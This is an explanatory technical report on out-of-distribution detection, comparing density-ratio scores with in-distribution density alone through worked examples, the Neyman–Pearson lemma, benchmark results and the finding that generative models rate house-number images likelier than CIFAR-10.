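# Density ratios and energy scores in out-of-distribution detection, and whether outlier density estimates help

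## How detectors score inputs and how they are judged

Out-of-distribution detection is the problem of recognising inputs that do not come from the kind of data a machine-learning model was trained on. The model is usually a classifier, which assigns every input to one of a fixed list of classes, often with high probability, even when none of them fits. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its top class received an average probability of 91%. A detector works alongside the classifier and tries to catch such inputs, so that the system can ask a person, give a safe reply or decline to answer.

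*An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) opens with the example of a personal finance chatbot that assigns each query to an intent, meaning the action the user wants. A customer asks for an account balance, and the chatbot answers correctly. The customer then makes two queries that match none of the chatbot's intents. The chatbot mistakes the first for a known request and gives an unrelated reply, but it correctly responds to the second with a fallback message saying that it cannot help. The balance query is in-distribution and the other two are outliers. Larson and colleagues consider a missed outlier worse than a false alarm, because a missed outlier gives the user a completely wrong response, while a false alarm only prompts the user to try again. A bank might disagree if the false alarm occurred when a customer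 was reporting a stolen card.

### Scores, densities and logits

A detector assigns each input a score and flags the input as out-of-distribution if the score exceeds a threshold. In this report, a higher score means the input is more outlier-like. Many papers use the opposite sign, and the formulas below reverse it where necessary. Developers rarely know the outliers in advance, so they commonly set the threshold using in-distribution data alone, for instance at the value that 95% of it scores below.

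One natural way to score an input is by its rarity. A probability density p(x) measures how concentrated a distribution is near x. Bank customers' queries lie close together around "what is my balance", so the in-distribution density, p_in(x), is high there, while it is close to zero around a question about football. A density can exceed one, so it is not itself a probability, and its value matters only relative to its value at other points. Estimating p_in directly is hard because text and images have so many dimensions, so most detectors start from quantities that a trained classifier already computes.

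A neural classifier first turns the input into a list of numbers, its features z. From these it computes one real number per class, the logit f_c(x), and the softmax function then converts the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

p(c | x) = exp(f_c(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x))

Logits of 3, 1 and 0, for example, become probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

### FPR95 and AUROC

Suppose a detector has scored 20 queries that the chatbot can handle and five that it cannot. The numbers are invented.

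| Queries | Scores, lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| 20 in-distribution | 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 11, 12, 14, 15, 17, 18, 20, 21, 23, 24, 26, 30, 41, 70 |
| 5 outliers | 28, 38, 55, 64, 90 |

FPR95, the false-positive rate at 95% true positives, is the share of outliers that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. Lower is better. In an example with 20 in-distribution customers and five outliers, a detector that accepts scores up to 41 accepts 19 of the customers and wrongly flags the one who scores 70. It also accepts two of the outliers, which score 28 and 38, so its FPR95 is 40%.

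A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows how the true-positive rate changes with the false-positive rate as the threshold moves over its whole range. AUROC is the area under this curve. It equals the probability that a random outlier scores higher than a random in-distribution input. The table has 20 × 5 = 100 such pairs. The outlier at 28 scores higher than 17 in-distribution queries, the one at 38 higher than 18, those at 55 and 64 higher than 19 each, and the one at 90 higher than all 20. The outlier therefore scores higher in 93 of the 100 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 93%. Random guessing would give 50%.

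Papers define FPR95 in two ways. The definition above, also used in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), treats in-distribution inputs as the positive class, so a false positive is an accepted outlier. Other papers treat outliers as positive, including *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) and *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023). FPR95 is then the share of in-distribution inputs that raise a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of outliers. In the table above, catching at least 95% of the five outliers means catching all five, which lowers the threshold to 28. The queries at 30, 41 and 70 then raise false alarms, so FPR95 is 3/20, or 15%, compared with 40% under the first definition. Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification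 of Maritime Objects*, found unacknowledged switches between the two definitions among papers that cite one another.

Both metrics depend only on how the scores rank the inputs. Doubling every score in the table and adding seven moves the threshold from 41 to 89, but the same inputs fall on each side of it. Any strictly increasing function, such as the logarithm, also preserves the ranking, so a ratio and its logarithm give the same detector. A detector also doesn't need a normalised density, because multiplying every value by the same unknown constant doesn't affect the ranking. When a detector adds two scores together, however, rescaling one of them first can change the order of the sums.

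Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that AUROC also stays the same if one swaps which class is positive and flips the sign of the score. FPR95 can then change, as the 40% and 15% figures show.

Neither metric depends on how common outliers are. If 100 of 10,000 queries are outliers, a detector with the example's 40% FPR95 catches 60 of them but also flags 495 of the 9,900 ordinary queries, so only about one flag in nine is correct. The share of outliers in deployment is usually unknown, which is a reason to compare detectors by how well they rank inputs, but a detector with a good AUROC can still raise too many false alarms.

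### Four baseline scores

The oldest of the standard baselines is the maximum softmax probability of Hendrycks and Gimpel:

S_MSP(x) = −max_c p(c | x)

They found that the top probability is a poor measure of confidence in absolute terms, as in the example of noise that received 91%. But they also found that it tends to be lower for outliers than for inputs the classifier gets right, which is enough for ranking inputs.

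Its weakness shows when many classes resemble one another. Let a customer's query fit two nearly identical intents, with logits of 9, 9 and 1. The softmax splits the probability and the top value is just under 0.50. An off-topic query with logits of 3, 1 and 0 gets 0.84, and so looks more familiar than the genuine one. For this reason Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed to skip the softmax and use the maximum logit:

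S_logit(x) = −max_c f_c(x)

The genuine query now scores −9 and the off-topic one −3, so they are ranked correctly. With a classifier that distinguishes 365 kinds of scene, average AUROC rose from 76.0% to 85.8%, but on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, it rose by only 0.14 points. The energy score is similar but uses all the logits. It is the negative log of the sum of their exponentials.

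Two other baselines ignore the logits and measure distance among the features. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector μ_c of each class and a single covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, which records how the training features spread around their class means. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest mean:

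S_Maha(x) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The inverse covariance rescales the space so that a step counts for more in directions where the training features vary little. Lee and colleagues add two refinements, a small perturbation of the input and a weighted sum of scores from several layers of the network. With CIFAR-10 as training data and photographs of house numbers as outliers, the refinements together raised the share of outliers caught at the 95% threshold from 54.5% to 96.4%, equivalent to a drop in FPR95 from 45.5% to 3.6%.

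The Mahalanobis score assumes that each class forms a Gaussian cloud. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a normality test on the features of a trained network, and the features failed it. Their own score makes no assumption about shape. It scales every feature vector to length one, u = z/‖z‖, and takes the distance to the k-th nearest training feature u_(k):

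S_kNN(x) = ‖u − u_(k)‖

On CIFAR-10, with the same network for both, the average FPR95 was 29.2%, against 37.9% for the Mahalanobis distance. But the Mahalanobis distance did far better on house numbers (9.2% against 28.0%) and far worse on photographs of places (83.5% against 47.8%). Under suitable assumptions, both distances are implicit estimates of p_in.

Lin and Gu (2023), in *FLatS*, ran all four baselines on a text classifier. Two of their test sets were CLINC150, the 150-intent collection of Larson and colleagues, and Banking77, a set of finely divided banking intents of which some serve as outliers. Their results, in per cent:

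| Score | Banking77 AUROC | Banking77 FPR95 | CLINC150 AUROC | CLINC150 FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 83.35 | 56.20 | 95.72 | 19.08 |
| Maximum logit | 82.62 | 50.65 | 96.36 | 16.40 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 92.64 | 41.54 | 97.57 | 12.26 |
| k-th nearest neighbour | 92.74 | 42.04 | 97.53 | 13.50 |

Lin and Gu do not say which definition of FPR95 they use. Their appendix treats outliers as the positive class when deriving AUROC, which suggests that their FPR95 figures measure the share of in-distribution queries flagged as outliers. Of the methods in the first two rows, the maximum logit has the lower AUROC but the better FPR95 on Banking77. This can happen because AUROC averages over all thresholds, while FPR95 uses only one.

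Feature distances do not lead in every setting. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the maximum softmax probability reached an AUROC of 76.0% on the harder outliers, ahead of the nearest-neighbour distance at 71.1% and the Mahalanobis distance at 55.4%. Detection also depends on how the network was trained. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ImageNet classifiers that shared one architecture but differed in their training, and no detector was best on all of them. Training recipes that raised accuracy above the standard level tended to make detection slightly worse.

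### Detectors fitted after training and detectors trained with outliers

All four baselines are post-hoc, meaning they use a trained classifier without changing its weights. The classifier therefore keeps its accuracy, and computing the score requires no outliers. Other methods use outliers during training. Since the outliers the model will encounter later are unknown, developers use proxies, such as Wikipedia sentences or a large collection of web images. The outlier exposure method of Hendrycks and colleagues trains the classifier to assign equal probability to every class when it receives a proxy.

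A simpler variant gives outliers their own class. Larson and colleagues added a 151st intent, for out-of-scope queries, to BERT, a pretrained language model. With 100 out-of-scope training examples, it caught 40.3% of out-of-scope queries, fewer than the 52.3% caught by a threshold on BERT's probability with no outlier class. With 250 examples, it caught 59.2%.

The two families overlap more than their names suggest. Many post-hoc scores have settings to tune, such as the number of neighbours k, and both Zhang and colleagues and Krumpl and colleagues tune them on a validation set that includes outliers. Zhang and colleagues keep the classes of the validation outliers separate from those in the test set, a precaution earlier work often neglected.

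### Near and far outliers

Near outliers closely resemble the training data, while far outliers are clearly different from it. For the banking chatbot, a question about a banking service it does not support is near, and one about last night's match is far. *Domain Adaptation in Intent Classification Systems* (2024) describes a version of the banking benchmark that contains both kinds. This version keeps 50 of the 77 intents, uses queries from the other 27 as near outliers, and adds queries from outside banking as far outliers. Hendrycks and Gimpel saw this difference affect detection in 2016. Their detector, on a model trained to tag words in newspaper text, reached an AUROC of 80% against tweets but only 61% against blog posts, whose style is closer to the newspaper's.

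Benchmarks separate near outliers from far ones in different ways. In *OpenOOD* (2022), near outliers differ from the training data only in meaning, while far outliers also differ in style or domain. Its successor, OpenOOD v1.5, sorts by content for small images, but for ImageNet it sorts the test sets by how badly existing detectors do on them. Part of the performance gap between near and far outliers on ImageNet therefore comes from how the benchmark sorts them. The strongest post-hoc method in that comparison, ASH, which prunes the network's internal activations before scoring, reached 95.7% AUROC on far outliers and 78.2% on near ones. *Don't Replace, Complement* (November 2026) likewise describes post-hoc methods as highly effective on far outliers and degraded on near ones.

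Some of the apparent difficulty comes from faulty test sets. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) inspected 400 random images from each of the common outlier sets for ImageNet, looking for objects from ImageNet's own classes. They found such objects in 41.6% of the images from SSB-hard, one of the two near-outlier sets in OpenOOD v1.5. A perfect detector should accept those images at the same rate as other in-distribution inputs, so its measured FPR95 on the set would still be about 40%. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a cruder fault, in which the evaluator names a class as the outlier after the model has trained on it.

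Near outliers remain hard to detect even on clean test sets, perhaps partly because all four baselines measure how well an input fits the known data and none contains any description of the outliers. A query about an unsupported banking service can fit the known data quite well and still be far more typical of the queries the chatbot cannot handle. Lin and Gu conclude that a detector should score inputs by the ratio p_out(x)/p_in(x), where p_out is the density of the outliers it will meet and p_in is the density of the known data. Nobody knows p_out, so it has to be estimated from proxies that may look nothing like the real outliers. This leaves open whether a detector should try to estimate what outliers look like or would do better with a good model of the data it already has.

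## The case for scoring by the ratio of two densities

The idea that a detector should compare two distributions is older than deep learning. Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, studied a neural network that monitored oil flow in pipelines. Industrial users hesitated to rely on such networks because they could fail on unfamiliar inputs, so he devised a measure of novelty and related it to the reliability of the network's outputs.

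Later authors credit him with two different ideas. Zhang and Wischik (2022) credit him with treating detection as a choice between two models of where an input came from, p_in and p_out, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) credits him with a simpler rule, a threshold on the log-likelihood under p_in alone. The two accounts are compatible because the choice between two distributions reduces to a threshold on p_in if the novel inputs are uniformly distributed, as Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) explain in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. The simpler rule therefore rests on an assumption about the outliers.

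### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

Suppose for now that both densities are known exactly. A detector flags input x with probability φ(x), which is usually 0 or 1. Its false-alarm rate F is the share of in-distribution inputs that it flags, and its detection rate D is the share of outliers that it flags:

F(φ) = ∫ φ(x) p_in(x) dx,  D(φ) = ∫ φ(x) p_out(x) dx

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 which detector has the highest detection rate among all those with a false-alarm rate of at most α. It compares the density ratio r(x) = p_out(x)/p_in(x) with a threshold λ:

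φ*(x) = 1 if r(x) > λ,  φ*(x) = 0 if r(x) < λ

If r(x) equals λ exactly, the detector flags the input with whatever probability brings the false-alarm rate to α.

The proof is short. Let φ be any other detector with F(φ) ≤ α, and consider the product

[φ*(x) − φ(x)] · [p_out(x) − λ p_in(x)]

Where the second bracket is positive, φ* is 1, so the first bracket cannot be negative. Where the second bracket is negative, φ* is 0, so the first cannot be positive. The product is therefore never negative, and neither is its integral, which gives

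D(φ*) − D(φ) ≥ λ [F(φ*) − F(φ)] ≥ 0

The last step holds because F(φ*) equals α and F(φ) is no larger. So φ* catches at least as many outliers as φ does.

Tabri (2026), in *A Partial-Matching Proof of the Neyman–Pearson Lemma*, illustrates the result with only three possible inputs:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability if in-distribution | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Probability if outlier | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
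| Ratio | 0.4 | 1 | 2.5 |

If the false-alarm rate can be at most 0.35, the best detector flags every c, which adds 0.2 to the rate, and half of the b's, which add the remaining 0.15. It catches 0.5 + 0.15, or 65%, of the outliers. A detector that flags every b and a quarter of the c's has the same false-alarm rate but catches only 42.5%. The ratio is the share of outliers caught per unit of false-alarm rate, so the best detector flags the values with the highest ratio first.

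The ratio is also optimal on the usual metrics. With α at 5%, the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, and the share of outliers it misses, FPR95, is as small as possible. The same argument holds at every other α, so no other score's ROC curve rises above the ratio's at any point or has a larger area under it. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, draw this conclusion for AUROC and for the other definition of FPR95, since both can be read from the same curve. On Banking77, the maximum logit and the maximum softmax probability each won on one metric, but neither could beat the exact ratio on either.

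Developers may prefer to weigh the two errors by cost. If a false alarm costs c₁ and a missed outlier costs c₂, the weighted sum of the error rates is

c₁ F(φ) + c₂ [1 − D(φ)] = c₂ + ∫ φ(x) [c₁ p_in(x) − c₂ p_out(x)] dx

The sum is smallest when the detector flags exactly the inputs that make the bracket negative, which are those with r(x) > c₁/c₂. As Paplhám and colleagues note, the cost version changes only the threshold. *Accelerating Discovery* (2026), a particle physics paper, proves the lemma itself in much the same way, with a Lagrange multiplier in place of the cost.

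### The probability that an input is in-distribution

One can reach the same score through Bayes' rule. Suppose a share π of all incoming inputs are outliers. The probability that a given input x is in-distribution is then

p(in | x) = (1 − π) p_in(x) / [(1 − π) p_in(x) + π p_out(x)] = 1 / [1 + (π/(1 − π)) · r(x)]

Dividing top and bottom by (1 − π) p_in(x) gives the second form. For any π strictly between 0 and 1, this probability falls as r(x) rises, so it gives the same ranking of inputs as the ratio, in reverse order. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) proves this equivalence for every mixing weight.

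Suppose the outlier density is 10 times the in-distribution density at one input and twice it at another. If 1% of inputs are outliers, the probabilities that these two are in-distribution are 90.8% and 98.0%. If half are outliers, the probabilities fall to 9.1% and 33.3%. The first input is more likely to be an outlier than the second in both cases, but its probability of being an outlier exceeds 50% only when half of all inputs are outliers.

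The mixing weight does affect the choice of threshold. If missing an outlier is ten times as bad as raising a false alarm, and outliers are as common as ordinary inputs, the best policy is to flag inputs with a ratio above 0.1. If only 1% of inputs are outliers, the threshold rises to 9.9, because there are then 99 ordinary inputs that could trigger a false alarm for every outlier.

Because of this equivalence, a developer with samples from both distributions can train a binary classifier to tell them apart and recover the ratio from its output probabilities, without fitting either density. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Class Ratio Estimation* (2022) uses this method, arguing that training one or two complex generative models is unnecessary if only their ratio matters.

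### An outlier in the middle of the known data

Lin and Gu use a one-dimensional example to show how far the ratio can differ from the in-distribution density. In-distribution inputs follow N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Outliers follow N(0, 0.01), which has the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.1, so they form a narrow spike in the middle of the known data. Dividing the two densities gives

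r(x) = 10 · exp(−x²/0.02) / exp(−x²/2) = 10 · exp(−49.5x²)

The in-distribution density is 0.40 at the point 0 and 0.24 at the point 1, so a detector that flags low densities ranks 1 as more suspicious. But the ratio of the outlier density to the in-distribution density is 10 at 0 and 10·exp(−49.5), or about 3 × 10⁻²¹, at 1, because inputs at 0 are typical of both distributions and outliers almost never reach 1.

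In this example the two scores order all inputs in exactly opposite ways, since the ratio falls with distance from zero while the rarity of an input under p_in rises with it. One can work out both metrics from the normal distribution:

| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio | 93.7% | 53.1% |
| Low in-distribution density | 6.3% | 100.0% |

Scoring by the ratio still misses more than half of the outliers at the usual threshold. No detector could do better, because many in-distribution inputs also lie near zero. An optimal score can therefore be too inaccurate to use, and this overlap may sometimes be why near outliers are hard to catch.

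Zhang and Wischik use almost the same example to explain a finding that had puzzled researchers. Generative models trained on CIFAR-10 assign higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own test images. The average of log p_in is −½ log 2π − ε²/2 for outliers from N(0, ε²) and −½ log 2π − ½ for in-distribution inputs, or −0.92 and −1.42 when ε = 0.1. The outliers have the higher average log-likelihood even though the density is exact, so such a result need not mean that the model learned its training data badly.

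Another advantage of the ratio is that it does not depend on the coordinates used to describe the inputs. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) shows that a density score can change with the coordinates, even when the densities are exact. Suppose someone records y = eˣ instead of x. By the change-of-variables rule, the density of y is the density of x divided by eˣ. At x = 0 the in-distribution density stays at 0.40, but at x = −1 it rises from 0.24 to 0.66, so the two points swap places in the ranking. The ratio stays the same because both densities are divided by the same factor, which cancels.

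### Choosing the second density

To score by a ratio, a developer needs a proxy for p_out, and Zhang and Wischik show that many published scores are likelihood ratios that differ mainly in their choice of proxy. They write the ratio with p_in in the numerator. The table has the proxy there instead, so that higher scores indicate more outlier-like inputs, and it omits constants that don't affect the ranking.

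| Proxy for the outlier density | Resulting score |
|---|---|
| A constant | 1 / p_in(x) |
| Density of a large, general image collection | p_general(x) / p_in(x) |
| Density of training images after random perturbation | p_perturbed(x) / p_in(x) |
| 2 to the power −L(x), where L(x) is the image's compressed length in bits | −log₂ p_in(x) − L(x) |
| Density from a model that sees only small patches of the image | p_local(x) / p_in(x) |
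| exp(H(x)) · p_in(x), where H(x) is the entropy of the classifier's output | H(x) |

The perturbation in the third row is meant to destroy the objects in an image and preserve the statistics of its background. Suppose that the density of an image factors into a part for the objects, x_S, and a part for the background, x_B. Then

p_perturbed(x) / p_in(x) = [p_perturbed(x_S) / p_in(x_S)] · [p_perturbed(x_B) / p_in(x_B)]

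If perturbation doesn't change the background, the last factor is close to 1. The remaining ratio covers only the objects, and computing it doesn't require separating objects from background in any image.

The compression score corrects for a different problem, the tendency of generative models to assign high densities to plain images, which can make a plain outlier look in-distribution. A plain image also compresses to few bits, which gives it a high proxy density, so the two effects offset each other in the ratio. The entropy in the last row is highest when the classifier spreads its probability evenly over the classes.

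Zhang and Wischik argue that the ratio is the principled score from the start, though researchers often present such scores as repairs for a likelihood that has failed. In their view, scoring by p_in alone is the special case in which the proxy is a constant. They even propose defining the semantics of the in-distribution data as the features it has that the proxy lacks, because attempts to define semantics directly have been vague.

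However, their framework covers good and bad detectors alike. For any positive, bounded score s(x), one can define a proxy density proportional to s(x) · p_in(x). The ratio of this proxy to p_in is proportional to s(x), so the score is optimal against that proxy. The entropy row is an example, and Zhang and Wischik say that they know of no work on what its proxy looks like. Even a score that ranks inputs by the brightness of their top-left pixel is a likelihood ratio for some distribution of outliers. The ratio form is therefore a reason to use a score only if the proxy resembles the outliers that the detector will be used on.

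The framework is still useful because it makes a detector's assumptions explicit. For example, the compression score is optimal if outliers become half as likely with every extra bit of compressed length, and someone using it can ask whether that describes the inputs they expect. Zhang and Wischik leave open which proxies work against many different kinds of outlier, and a wrong proxy can make a detector less accurate. They suspect that large collections of real images work better than altered training images because the real images overlap more with the outliers in the test sets.

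### Many possible kinds of outlier

The lemma covers a choice between p_in and one known alternative, though Lin and Gu call the ratio test "uniformly most powerful". *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), which applies the ratio to each pixel of an image, uses the same term. A uniformly most powerful test has the highest detection rate at a given false-alarm rate against every member of a family of alternatives. Lin and Gu's appendix gives this definition, but their proof concerns a single outlier distribution, so "uniformly" adds nothing. This is true even though their null hypothesis is that the input is an outlier, the reverse of the usual arrangement.

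In general no such test exists for a family. Suppose that the outliers in the two-Gaussian example may follow either the narrow N(0, 0.01) or the wide N(0, 100), whose standard deviation is 10. Against wide outliers the ratio is 0.1 · exp(0.495x²), which rises with distance from zero. The best detector against one kind therefore ranks inputs in the opposite order from the best detector against the other. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detection rates are as follows:

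| Detector | Inputs flagged | Narrow outliers caught | Wide outliers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio for narrow outliers | Within 0.063 of zero | 46.9% | 0.5% |
| Ratio for wide outliers | More than 1.96 from zero | 0.0% | 84.5% |
| Ratio for an equal mixture | Within 0.059 of zero or more than 2.99 from it | 44.6% | 77.0% |

The first two detectors flag regions that don't overlap, so no single detector can match both. The third uses the average of the two outlier densities as its p_out. A detector's rate against this average density is the average of its rates against the two kinds of outlier, so by the lemma no detector has a higher average rate than the third. Its losses are small in this case, at 2.3 percentage points on the narrow outliers and 7.5 on the wide ones.

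But the mixture works well because its builder knew both kinds of outlier in advance. If a third kind appeared, clustered around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the mixture detector would miss almost all of it. A banking chatbot has a similar problem if its developers prepared for questions about football and about unsupported banking services, and a customer then pastes in a page of computer code. The builder must also choose the mixture's weights by judging which outliers matter most, because the lemma does not determine them.

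A uniformly most powerful test exists if the density ratio ranks inputs in the same order for every alternative. For example, if outliers could follow any normal distribution with mean 0 and a variance above 1, distance from zero would be the best score against all of them. Without such a restriction, a universal detector is unlikely to exist. Järve and colleagues cite a theorem by Fang and colleagues that no method can learn to detect every kind of outlier perfectly from in-distribution data alone.

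Zhang and Wischik accept a low p_in as a reasonable sign that an input is unusual for the known data, but they avoid part of the difficulty by defining out-of-distribution detection narrowly, as deciding whether an input came from another, specified distribution. The ratio is the right score for that task. In deployment, though, nobody specifies the other distribution, and a developer may want to catch any unusual input, wherever it came from.

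### Estimated densities

The lemma also assumes exact densities, whereas a real detector estimates p_in from a finite sample and p_out from a proxy. Bitterwolf and colleagues caution that their own equivalence results describe what each method would learn in the limit, and that convergence to that limit can be infinitely slow. Two methods that would learn the same ratio in the limit can therefore rank inputs differently after training on the same data.

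An estimation error matters only if it changes how the detector ranks inputs. Suppose a developer in the two-Gaussian example estimates the standard deviation of the narrow outliers as 0.3 instead of 0.1. The estimated outlier density at zero is then only a third of its true value, but the estimated ratio still falls with distance from zero, so the detector ranks every input correctly. Small errors can do more damage where p_in and p_out are nearly proportional, because the true ratios there are so close together that a slight error reorders them.

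Estimating a second density also adds a second source of error. The logarithm of the ratio is log p_out(x) − log p_in(x), and if the errors in the two terms are unrelated, their variances add. Leaving out the first term amounts to estimating log p_out by a constant. With the best constant, the mean squared error of that estimate is the variance of log p_out across inputs. If a model's estimate of log p_out has a larger error than this, including it makes the log-ratio less accurate than leaving it out. But if the two estimates share errors, as two similar models trained on similar images might, the subtraction cancels part of them, so a less accurate estimate of log p_out can still be worth including.

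Many detectors have a further limit because they estimate the densities of a network's features rather than of its inputs. An invertible change of coordinates preserves the ratio, but a classifier's features usually discard information. For example, a banking classifier's features might omit the currency named in a query because it never helps to identify the intent. If the outliers are queries about an unsupported currency, the two feature densities could be nearly identical, and even their exact ratio would detect the outliers little better than chance.

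## The case for in-distribution density alone

A developer who knows nothing about the outliers usually has plenty of in-distribution data and can put all the available effort into estimating p_in. Using p_in alone is the best possible strategy if outliers spread evenly over the input space, even though it looks poor in the example where they form a narrow spike. When outliers are evenly spread, their density is a constant c, so the ratio is c/p_in(x) and no detector beats a threshold on p_in.

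### What a density score assumes about outliers

Uniform outliers are sufficient but not necessary for this result. Järve and colleagues show that density gives the optimal ranking whenever the ratio depends on x only through p_in(x) and falls as p_in(x) rises. The wide outliers from N(0, 100) meet this condition when the known data follow N(0, 1), because their density is proportional to p_in(x)^0.01, which makes the ratio proportional to p_in(x)^(−0.99).

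A developer can also justify using density alone without assuming a particular outlier distribution, as long as the outlier density never exceeds some ceiling M. A detector that accepts a region of volume V then accepts at most a share M·V of the outliers, or 100% if that is lower, and the worst-case outlier distribution reaches that limit. Of all the regions that contain 95% of in-distribution inputs, the smallest is the one where p_in is highest, so a threshold on p_in gives the best guarantee. For N(0, 1), this region runs from −1.96 to 1.96, a length of 3.92, so with a ceiling of 0.1 the FPR95 cannot exceed 39.2%. The detector built for narrow outliers, which flags only inputs within 0.063 of zero, gives no guarantee, because every outlier might fall outside that interval.

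But a density score can fail when outliers are more likely at some inputs than at others with the same p_in. Suppose the known data follow N(0, 1) and the outliers are absolute values of draws from that distribution. Both groups then have the same distribution of p_in(x), so density detects the outliers no better than chance. The ratio of outlier density to p_in, which is 2 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, reaches an AUROC of 75%. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that, under mild conditions, every score computed from a single input does no better than chance on some outlier distributions, even if it uses the exact p_in.

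Bitterwolf and colleagues restate the assumption of uniform outliers in terms of a discriminator. Scale all pixel values to lie between 0 and 1, so that uniform noise has density 1 everywhere, and train a classifier to tell in-distribution images from the noise. With λ noise images for every real one, the optimal output is the earlier formula for p(in | x) with p_out(x) = 1:

p(in | x) = p_in(x) / [p_in(x) + λ]

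The output of an optimal discriminator between in-distribution images and uniform noise rises with p_in(x), so the discriminator and the density rank all inputs identically. Bitterwolf and colleagues see this result as evidence against density scores for images. They see no reason to expect a classifier that separates a few kinds of photograph from noise to be of much use on photographs of other things.

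The objection applies with more force to trained networks than to exact densities. The optimal discriminator would determine p_in(x) for every photograph, familiar or not. But a real network can separate photographs from static almost perfectly by checking whether neighbouring pixels have similar colours. The training loss is then close to zero, and further training changes little.

Photographs are also far from uniformly distributed. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, and encoding uniform noise takes 8 bits per value. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a generative model on photographs of house numbers that encodes them in only 2.06 bits per value. These photographs are therefore concentrated in a tiny fraction of the space of images, and any realistic upper bound M on their density is too high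 for the guarantee above to be useful.

### House numbers that look likelier than the training data

The main experiments of Nalisnick and colleagues tested the density score directly. They used Glow, a normalizing flow, which is an invertible network f that turns an image x into a noise vector z of the same size. Training makes the noise vectors of real images look like draws from a standard Gaussian, and the change-of-variables rule gives the density of any image exactly:

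log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The second term, the volume term, measures how much f stretches the space around x. Nalisnick and colleagues report likelihoods in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a more likely image.

| Glow trained on | Held-out images of the same kind | Outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST, handwritten digits) |
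| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN, house numbers) |

A gap of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits over an image's 3,072 values, so the model gives a typical house number about 2³³⁰⁰ times the density of a typical CIFAR-10 test image. The whole histogram of house numbers sits at higher likelihoods, so the gap is not due to a few odd images. Flagging low-density images therefore does much worse than chance. *Geometry over Density* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 4.6% for a likelihood score on this pair.

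Glow models trained on celebrity faces or ImageNet also assign higher likelihood to house numbers than to the kind of images they were trained on. Two other kinds of generative model, PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder, show the same effect on both pairs in the table. Averaging five Glow models changed almost nothing, and stopping training early did not help because house numbers had the higher likelihood throughout training. But a Glow model trained on house numbers does not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10.

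Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected the volume term, which was much higher for house numbers, whereas the noise term was slightly lower, as one would hope. Yet a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every image showed the same effect. They then approximated log p by a second-order expansion around the mean pixel values, which are roughly equal in the two collections. In one dimension the difference in average log-likelihood becomes

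½ · (d²/dx² log p) · (σ²_out − σ²_in)

Near the peak of a bell-shaped density the second derivative is negative, so the data with the smaller variance get the higher likelihood. With N(0, 1) as the model and outliers of variance 0.01, the formula gives ½ · (−1) · (0.01 − 1) = 0.495, which matches the gap in the narrow-spike example. House numbers vary less than CIFAR-10 in all three colour channels (49.6, 52.7 and 53.6, against 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1). For the constant-volume Glow, the predicted likelihood is higher for house numbers whatever the network's weights.

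Nalisnick and colleagues write that images of house numbers "sit inside of" CIFAR-10. Greying an image, which moves its pixels towards the middle of the range, raised its likelihood, as the formula predicts. Images of a single flat colour got the highest likelihoods. However, the expansion takes the fitted model's curvature as given, so it cannot show whether the exact density of CIFAR-10 would have ranked the images differently.

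### Estimation error

A second paper by Nalisnick and co-authors, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), starts from the fact that a high-density region can contain almost no data. A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions is densest at its centre, but nearly all its draws lie about 55 units away (the square root of 3,072), because there is vastly more volume further out. The paper therefore proposes flagging inputs whose likelihood is unusually high as well as those whose likelihood is unusually low. On this view, house numbers may lie in a dense region that CIFAR-10 images hardly ever reach, so the high likelihood the model assigns them may not be an error.

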